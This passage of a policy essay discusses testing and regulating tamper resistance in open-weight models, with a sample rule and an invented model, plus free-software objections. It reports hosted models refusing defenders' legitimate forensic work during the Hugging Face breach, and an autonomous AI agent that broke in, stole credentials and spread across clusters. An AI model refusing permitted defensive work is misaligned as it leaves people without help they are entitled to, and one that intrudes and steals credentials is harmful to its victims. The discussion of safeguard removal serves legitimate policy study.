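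| Infrastructure | What anyone can get | Restricted equipment, borrowed or owned | Large permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | A week to a month | Over six months |

Five attributes have five tiers each and infrastructure has four, which gives 12,500 possible attacker profiles. A regulator would have to pick a few. Even so, the taxonomy is a big improvement on current practice. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve developers in April 2026 and found that many used labels such as "well-resourced" without defining them. The start-up Magic was unusually precise, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Nvidia's policy didn't describe an attacker.

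Zhang's profiles treat the attacker as one person or group, which doesn't quite fit open weights, because one person can remove a model's safeguards and another can use the result. Retraining a model requires the second-highest tier of technical skill, but using the retrained copy may require only the lowest. A rule should therefore have a separate profile for each.

The attack budget should be based on the first profile and include the cost of data and the number of attempts testers get. Zhang asks whether 5 or 100 attempts at a task better reflect an attacker's time and money, and the choice can change the result from a fail to a pass.

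A coalition called for mandatory, independent audits against government standards in a letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The letter doesn't mention open weights, but the argument applies especially to them, because a developer that tests its own safeguard has an incentive to stop looking for attacks once the model passes. One of the signatories, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and might gain work from such a law.

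### A sample rule and an invented model

The following example shows what a rule for biological risk might look like. The numbers are invented, and the scores come from a hypothetical test of how much practical help a model gives a novice.

1. Before publishing a model's weights, the developer removes the refusals and lets the regulator fine-tune the model on dangerous material that the regulator keeps for this purpose. If the model then scores 60 or more, the rest of the rule applies.
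2. Independent testers play the part of a group of four to twelve people who know how to retrain models, have some expertise in biology and use only equipment that anyone can rent.
3. The testers have one month and $50,000 for computing and data. They don't get the regulator's material. Their own labour doesn't count towards the budget, and neither does anything they can download for free.
4. The developer may publish the weights if the testers' best attempt scores no more than 50, or no more than the best open-weight model already public scores after the same treatment.
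5. The regulator chooses the testers. They choose their attacks after the developer has handed over the final weights.
6. A pass expires after 90 days if the developer hasn't published the weights. If a new attack defeats the safeguard after publication, the developer must warn the regulator, hosting sites and defenders, and later models with the same safeguard must withstand that attack.

The first clause identifies which models need a lasting safeguard. It supplies the regulator with the missing data, so the test measures what the model could do if getting the data were no obstacle. The 10-point gap between the two thresholds allows for attacks that the testers don't find.

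Tern is an invented model whose developer filtered its training data and then trained it to refuse dangerous requests:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Tern as shipped | 12 |
| Tern after the regulator's fine-tuning | 68 |
| Average of the testers' 30 attempts | 31 |
| The testers' best attempt | 56 |
| Best open-weight model already public, after the same treatment | 45 |

Tern scores above 60 on the regulator's test, so it needs a lasting safeguard. The testers' best attempt scores 56, above both 50 and 45, so the developer must keep the weights private for now. A rule based on the average score would have allowed Tern's release.

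The developer filters the data more strictly, trains the model again and resubmits it. The testers' best attempt now scores 48, so the developer publishes Tern. If the rule had assumed an attacker in the next budget tier, with up to $1 million, the testers might have reached 64 and Tern would have stayed private. The assumed attacker can matter as much as the quality of the safeguard, and choosing one is a political decision about how much risk to accept.

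Eight months after the release, someone posts a suitable dataset online for free, so anyone can now raise Tern's score to 66 for a few hundred dollars. The warnings help defenders and the next model will face a harder test, but Tern's weights stay in circulation. The rule delayed the danger by eight months, and whether that was enough depends on what defenders did in that time.

### Would the rule amount to a ban?

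When Anthropic said in July 2026 that it opposed a ban on open weights but wanted mandatory tests, critics objected that this amounted to a ban. Iaso (2026) argues in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* that calling for something that amounts to a ban is calling for a ban. Masnick, of the technology blog Techdirt, wrote in a headline that Anthropic just wanted to ban everything that makes open models good. According to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, an industry group, said that a ban "would be an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that use open models.

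The objection is right about a strict precondition but only partly right about the sample rule. Under that rule, a model needs no durable safeguard if it stays below 60 without its safeguards or adds nothing to the models already public. OpenAI similarly judged that gpt-oss would stay below OpenAI's own threshold without safeguards. For a biology model above both limits, data filtering might be enough to pass.

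In cybersecurity, the same rule would probably ban the strongest open models, since training material on hacking is easy to find and Moonshot's filter had only a small effect. Supporters of the rule should admit this and defend the ban on its merits.

### Developers abroad

An American rule wouldn't bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot or DeepSeek. Hedlin argues that if the United States abandoned open weights, Chinese models would spread further and the safety risks would get worse.

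The sample rule's fourth clause addresses part of this problem. If a foreign company publishes a model that scores 70 after tampering, an American developer may publish one that scores up to 70. The rule then blocks only models that would be more dangerous than any already available, where one country's restraint does make a difference. But the clause also lets the least careful developer in the world set the limit for everyone else.

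An international agreement would solve this better. Hedlin thinks one would be easier to reach if both countries built leading open-weight models, because each government would then be giving up something comparable. A proposal from a country without such models could look like an attempt to cripple a competitor. This argument favours a rule that American developers could realistically meet.

### Training to the test

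Once developers know the test, they can build safeguards that resist the attacks it uses but few others. Something like this happened by accident with TAR, whose first tests used attacks too similar to those used in its training.

The regulator can publish the attacker's profile, the budget and the pass mark, but keep the attacks secret and change them for each model. Developers might complain that a secret test is unfair, and two teams of testers could reach different verdicts on the same model. Zhang's comparison with medical research suggests a partial remedy. Researchers often register their plan for a trial before they start, so that they can't adjust it to suit the results. Testers could file their plan with the regulator in advance and publish it later, without any details that would help attackers.

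### Who pays for the tests

If five testers cost $20,000 each for a month, one round under the sample rule costs $150,000, including the attack budget. That is a small sum for a company that can train a model like Tern from scratch. Retraining after a failure would cost far more, and the delay could also cost far more.

Proving tamper resistance would be a heavy burden for a university or a start-up that adapts someone else's model, but most of them should never reach the third clause. A start-up that fine-tunes a public model to draft contracts adds no dangerous ability, so the regulator could presume that it passes unless evidence shows otherwise. The government could also pay for the tests, which would also keep testers from depending on developers for their income.

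Many of the companies Godfrey has in mind use open models without releasing any. They wouldn't have to pay for tests, but they would be worse off if fewer good models became available.

### Alternatives to a precondition

A capability limit would be simpler. The regulator would apply only the first clause of the sample rule and block any model that scored 60 or more, whatever its safeguards. Nobody would have to judge how long a safeguard lasts, which is the least reliable part of the process. But developers would gain nothing from building better safeguards, and society would never get the models that such safeguards could have made acceptable.

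Staged access keeps more of the benefits. Özcan and colleagues compare verified downloads to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which gives detailed health records only to approved researchers. The comparison is limited because a single leaked copy of a model's weights can reach everyone. If 500 researchers hold copies and each has a 0.2% chance per year of leaking one, the annual chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 20 researchers, it is about 4%. Verified downloads are therefore suitable for a small group, but a sandbox is safer for a large one.

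The government could also reward safer open models instead of forbidding unsafe ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate on security threats and on preventing the copying of their models. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. Those evaluations would have to include fine-tuning, or the laboratories could meet their schedule with models whose safeguards fine-tuning can remove in an afternoon. A fixed schedule also puts pressure on the evaluators to approve models in time.

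Hedlin wants public money for American open-weight developers, some of which struggle to raise capital because they give their main product away. His main proposal is an advance market commitment, in which the government promises a set sum to any laboratory that delivers a model meeting published criteria for performance and safety. The government would take no shares in the companies. He thinks it would need to offer tens of billions of dollars. He also suggests that government agencies prefer secure American open models when they buy AI, and that closed laboratories sell open ones the right to train on the closed models' answers.

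Hedlin doesn't specify the safety criteria, but they could include a durability test like the one in the sample rule. A developer whose model failed the test wouldn't receive the payment but could still publish the model. This avoids the objection that the policy is a ban, but it gives no incentive to a company that doesn't need the money. If no model met the criteria, the government would pay nothing and would learn that developers couldn't yet build a strong open model with durable safeguards.

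## Tamper resistance and the freedom to study and modify models

Open-source licences allow people to use, study, change and share what they download. A developer that trains a model to resist tampering is trying to make some of those changes fail. Tamper resistance is a technical limit on what people can do with a model, unlike the legal limit set by a licence that forbids harmful uses. How much users lose depends on which changes fail and who needs to make them.

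### What the freedoms promise

The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' control over their programs, lists four freedoms in the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, adapted them in 2024 to define open-source AI:

| Freedom | Free software | Open-source AI |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Run the program for any purpose | Use the system for any purpose, without asking permission |
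| Study | Study how the program works | Study how the system works and inspect its parts |
| Modify | Change the program to do what the user wants | Change the system for any purpose, including to alter its output |
| Share | Pass on copies, both original and modified | Pass on the system for any purpose, modified or not |

Both organisations require that users get the work in the form people prefer for making changes, as well as permission to change it. For a program, this form is the source code. For a model, the Open Source Initiative requires the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Most leading open-weight models already fall short because their developers keep the data and training code private.

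Ordinary refusals are compatible with these freedoms. The Free Software Foundation accepts that a program can reject some inputs for no good reason and still be free, because users can remove the code responsible. Similarly, users can train away a model's refusals. Tamper-resistant training removes that option. The foundation also considers a program nonfree if users may only make changes that somebody else regards as improvements. A model that users can fine-tune in any way except those its developer considers harmful comes close to that description.

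### Could a tamper-resistant model be open source?

A model with filtered training data could meet the 2024 definition, which doesn't require a model to cover any particular subject. The developer would have to describe its filtering methods and publish the code. It might not have to publish the text it removed, because the model wasn't trained on it.

Tamper-resistant training is harder to reconcile with the definition. A developer might harden a finished model against retraining on a dangerous subject and publish only the hardened weights under a permissive licence. The licence would grant every freedom, but the Open Source Initiative requires developers to release a system "under terms and in a way" that grants those freedoms, so the licence alone may not be enough.

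The developer's own engineers would probably also return to the unhardened copy to improve the model. That copy is then arguably the preferred form for making changes, and the hardened one resembles deliberately obscured source code, which the Free Software Foundation doesn't accept as source code. The developer could reply that the 2024 definition mentions intermediate versions of the weights only as an example of what a release might include. If the developer published the unhardened copy to settle the argument, attackers would download that copy instead, and the safeguard would be useless.

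A developer can't avoid the problem by calling such a model mostly open source, according to OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. OpenForum Europe argues that open source is binary, and that degrees of openness would undermine the test of whether people have the freedoms. That is a sensible way to keep the term clear, and the developer can call its model open-weight instead, as most developers already should.

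### The older dispute over locked devices

Free-software developers had a similar argument about TiVo's digital video recorders. The recorders ran only company-approved versions of free software, so owners could read and change the code but couldn't run their changed versions on the machines they had bought. The Free Software Foundation says this practice, which it calls "tivoization", turns the freedom to modify into "an empty pretense". The GNU Project's *Free Software Movement* counts a program as nonfree if the hardware won't run modified versions.

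The foundation responded with version 3 of its General Public License, GPLv3, in June 2007. The GNU Project's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3* explains that a company selling a device with GPLv3 software must give the owner whatever is needed to install a modified version, including cryptographic keys if necessary. The licence text, which NETGEAR reproduces in a product manual, also requires that nothing stop the modified software from working, or interfere with it, solely because someone modified it.

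Many projects never adopted GPLv3, including Linux, the most important one. *GPLv2 and installation requirements* (Corbet, 2026) suggests that if Linux had adopted it, much of the industry built around Linux might have withdrawn its support and moved to something else. In late 2025, a judge in a case against the television maker VIZIO ruled that GPLv2, the older licence Linux uses, doesn't require companies to supply signing keys.

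Corbet also describes a compromise used in Chromebook laptops, whose owners can switch to a developer mode that allows other software but disables some features. A comparable model would accept any fine-tuning but lose its dangerous abilities if someone tried to extend them. TAR, the 2024 tamper-resistance method, was much cruder because blocking an attack also left the model worse at everything else.

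The comparison with devices is imperfect for two reasons. First, GPLv3 requires the company to hand over the key to a locked recorder, but a hardened model has no key. The developer could only hand over an unhardened copy, and giving that copy to one user could unlock the model for everyone. Second, reprogramming a video recorder is unlikely to endanger anyone, but restoring a model's ability to help with a biological attack could.

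Dangerous machines are a closer comparison. In a comment on Corbet's article, a reader who had worked on potentially hazardous products suggested dividing them into a safety-critical part that can be changed only with secret keys and a part that owners can reprogram freely. Many people would accept this for an X-ray machine. Anyone who accepts it for a model gives up the principle that users may make any change they like, and has to decide how large the protected part should be.

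### What researchers and companies lose

Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Some such research requires removing a model's refusals, for example to find out how the model could help an attacker. A safeguard that stops a criminal with $50,000 from removing refusals will also stop most university laboratories.

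If outside testers can't get a hardened model to do something dangerous, they may not know whether it lacks the ability or the safeguard has held so far. The stronger the safeguard, the harder it is to tell. A developer that relies on this kind of defence should also let independent testers examine the unhardened copy, or nobody outside the company will be able to check which dangerous abilities the defence is blocking.

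Companies that adapt models for ordinary work would lose less from tamper resistance. The American legal technology company Harvey built its model Tenet on Kimi K3, according to Xinhua's *AI '통제 이탈' 논란 속...中 오픈웨이트 모델 존재감 부상* (2026). A company like Harvey wants a model to handle legal documents better, so it wouldn't notice a safeguard against learning about pathogens unless the safeguard also damaged the model's other skills, as TAR did. A vaccine company would be affected directly, because its legitimate training data may look much like the data the safeguard is supposed to block.

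### What happened at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-known case of safeguards obstructing a defender. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an autonomous AI agent got in through the system that processes datasets, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion.

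Investigators then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked their requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The team switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the credentials it mentioned inside the company.

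*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) and *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (Axios, 2026) report the same sequence of events. Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor Forlini names the models that failed, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. OpenAI (2026) revealed on 21 July that the attacker was a combination of its own models, which it was testing with reduced refusals.

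Some retellings exaggerated GLM-5.2's role. The headline of Wei's (2026) opinion piece, *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, credits it with stopping the attack. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) writes that Hugging Face used it to detect the breach as well as respond to it. Hugging Face's disclosure credits GLM-5.2 only with the forensic analysis and doesn't name the model that helped detect the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline from later that month, also links GLM-5.2 to the investigation. Xinhua wrongly reported that OpenAI had done the forensic work with a Chinese model.

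The guardrails that got in the way belonged to hosted services, so the case isn't direct evidence about tamper resistance. The disclosure also doesn't mention any retraining of GLM-5.2. Hugging Face benefited from being able to run a capable model that would do the work. If GLM-5.2 had refused too, the team could have tried to retrain it or looked for a copy without refusals. But if those refusals had been truly tamper-resistant, the team would have been stuck again, even though it was running the model on its own hardware.

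This is a strong reason not to make refusals permanent in cybersecurity, where investigators have to handle the same code as attackers. It is a much weaker reason in biology, where few people need a model's help with dangerous pathogens during an emergency.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but the company said in its disclosure that the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. David Sacks went further, writing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. He wrote this before OpenAI disclosed that the attacking models had been running with reduced refusals, which may be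 a reason for some limits.

### Who chooses what to lock

In early 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that the original avoided for political reasons, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and published the altered weights as R1 1776. Perplexity used the same freedom as someone who removes a model's refusals to help with weapons, because both retrain a model to address a subject that its developer trained it to avoid.

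A method that made refusals about nerve agents permanent could probably do the same for refusals about Tiananmen Square. Any developer could use it, as could any government with enough power over a developer. Thinking Machines argues that all models carry their makers' assumptions and biases, and that open weights make those choices "inspectable and revisable". Durable refusals would prevent people from revising those choices, though they might still be able to inspect them.

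Data filtering is less useful to a censor because it achieves little when the missing material is easy to find. Any encyclopedia outside China describes the massacre, so a foreign user could restore the missing facts to the model with little effort. Tamper-resistant training would be more dangerous in this respect if it worked well, because it could protect whatever restrictions its developer chose, even when the facts were easy to find.

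Özcan and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should treat responsibility for safeguards as part of openness. At a minimum, a developer that makes a model resist change should publish a list of the subjects it has locked, and outside testers should check that the model can still learn about other subjects. A law that requires tamper resistance should contain the list, so that officials can't extend it without public debate. This wouldn't restrain an authoritarian government, which could write whatever list it liked. Users elsewhere would then have to choose a different model, as buyers of locked devices do.

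### Resistance in one narrow area

One way to reduce the conflict is to make a model resist only a few dangerous kinds of retraining. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson and Mitchell, 2022) proposed an early version called task blocking, which trains a model to be hard to adapt to harmful tasks without making it worse at desirable ones. If this worked, Harvey could adapt a model as freely as before. Free-software advocates could still object that the developer decides which changes count as harmful, but few users would encounter the restriction.

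Nobody has shown that tamper resistance works reliably. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says current research aims to make removing a safeguard take an amount of work closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. It also reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples has broken leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. TAR was less durable and less narrow than its creators intended.

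Narrow resistance is still a reasonable goal in biology, where the dangerous material is a fairly small part of the subject. It is a doubtful goal in cybersecurity because attack and defence are so closely connected.

### Filtered models and the freedom to change them

A filtered model lacks some knowledge, but nothing in it prevents people from adding that knowledge. A vaccine laboratory can add what it needs by training the model on its own data. UK AISI reports that Anthropic, like the *Deep Ignorance* team, found that filtering reduced harmful abilities while preserving useful ones.

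This is the most convincing reply to the free-software objection. The Free Software Foundation's definition of the freedom to run a program doesn't depend on what the program can do, and a model with little knowledge of virology is like a program that lacks a feature. Users keep every freedom in the table if the developer also publishes what the 2024 definition requires.

The laboratory can restore the filtered knowledge because it has the data, but so can anyone else who obtains the data. The protection therefore depends on restricting the data rather than the model, and the people who hold dangerous data have to decide whom to share it with. That problem is familiar in biology, and restricting the data affects far fewer people than restricting everyone who downloads the model. Restricting data can't work for hacking material that is already public.

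### Unrestricted copies for vetted researchers

A developer could publish a restricted model and give approved researchers an unrestricted copy. OpenAI took a related step when it added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives approved defenders access to hosted models. But it announced this only after the intrusion, which had spread over a single weekend. A defender that applies for access during an attack is likely to get it too late.

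Vetted access doesn't satisfy the free-software definition, because the Free Software Foundation holds that withholding some of the freedoms from some users amounts to not granting those freedoms. In practice, a company that runs the vetting can turn away its critics, and a student or a small hospital may lack the credentials that a well-known firm has. The risk of leaks also limits how many people a developer can approve.

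Giving copies to a few vetted teams is still worthwhile for testing whether a safeguard works, especially if someone other than the developer selects the teams. But vetted access can't replace general access, because much useful research comes from people no committee would have thought to approve.

### A restricted model or none at all

Tamper resistance could still increase freedom overall if it leads a developer to publish a model it would otherwise keep private. People could then run the restricted version, study it and make most changes. Corbet makes a similar point about Linux, writing that a kernel nobody uses "provides no freedom at all".

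Whether this is right depends on what the developer would have done without the safeguard. Suppose users could carry out F useful projects with an unrestricted open model, L with a tamper-resistant one and C with a hosted one. If p is the chance that the developer would have published the unrestricted model anyway, users are better off on average with the tamper-resistant release if

L > pF + (1 − p)C, or p < (L − C) / (F − C).

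With invented values of 100 for F, 90 for L and 20 for C, the tamper-resistant release is better for users when p is below 87.5%. If side effects reduce L to 50, this limit falls to 37.5%.

The argument therefore works for a developer that would otherwise publish nothing, but not for a case like gpt-oss, which OpenAI judged acceptable to release even with its refusals removed. Making those refusals permanent would have restricted users' freedom to modify the model without making any further release possible.

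The formula also assumes that the safeguard holds. If it fails, the developer has published a model that it considered too dangerous to release without protection. At present, this reply can support publishing a model whose developer has filtered out scarce biological material and had outsiders try to restore it, but not a dangerous model protected only by tamper-resistant training.
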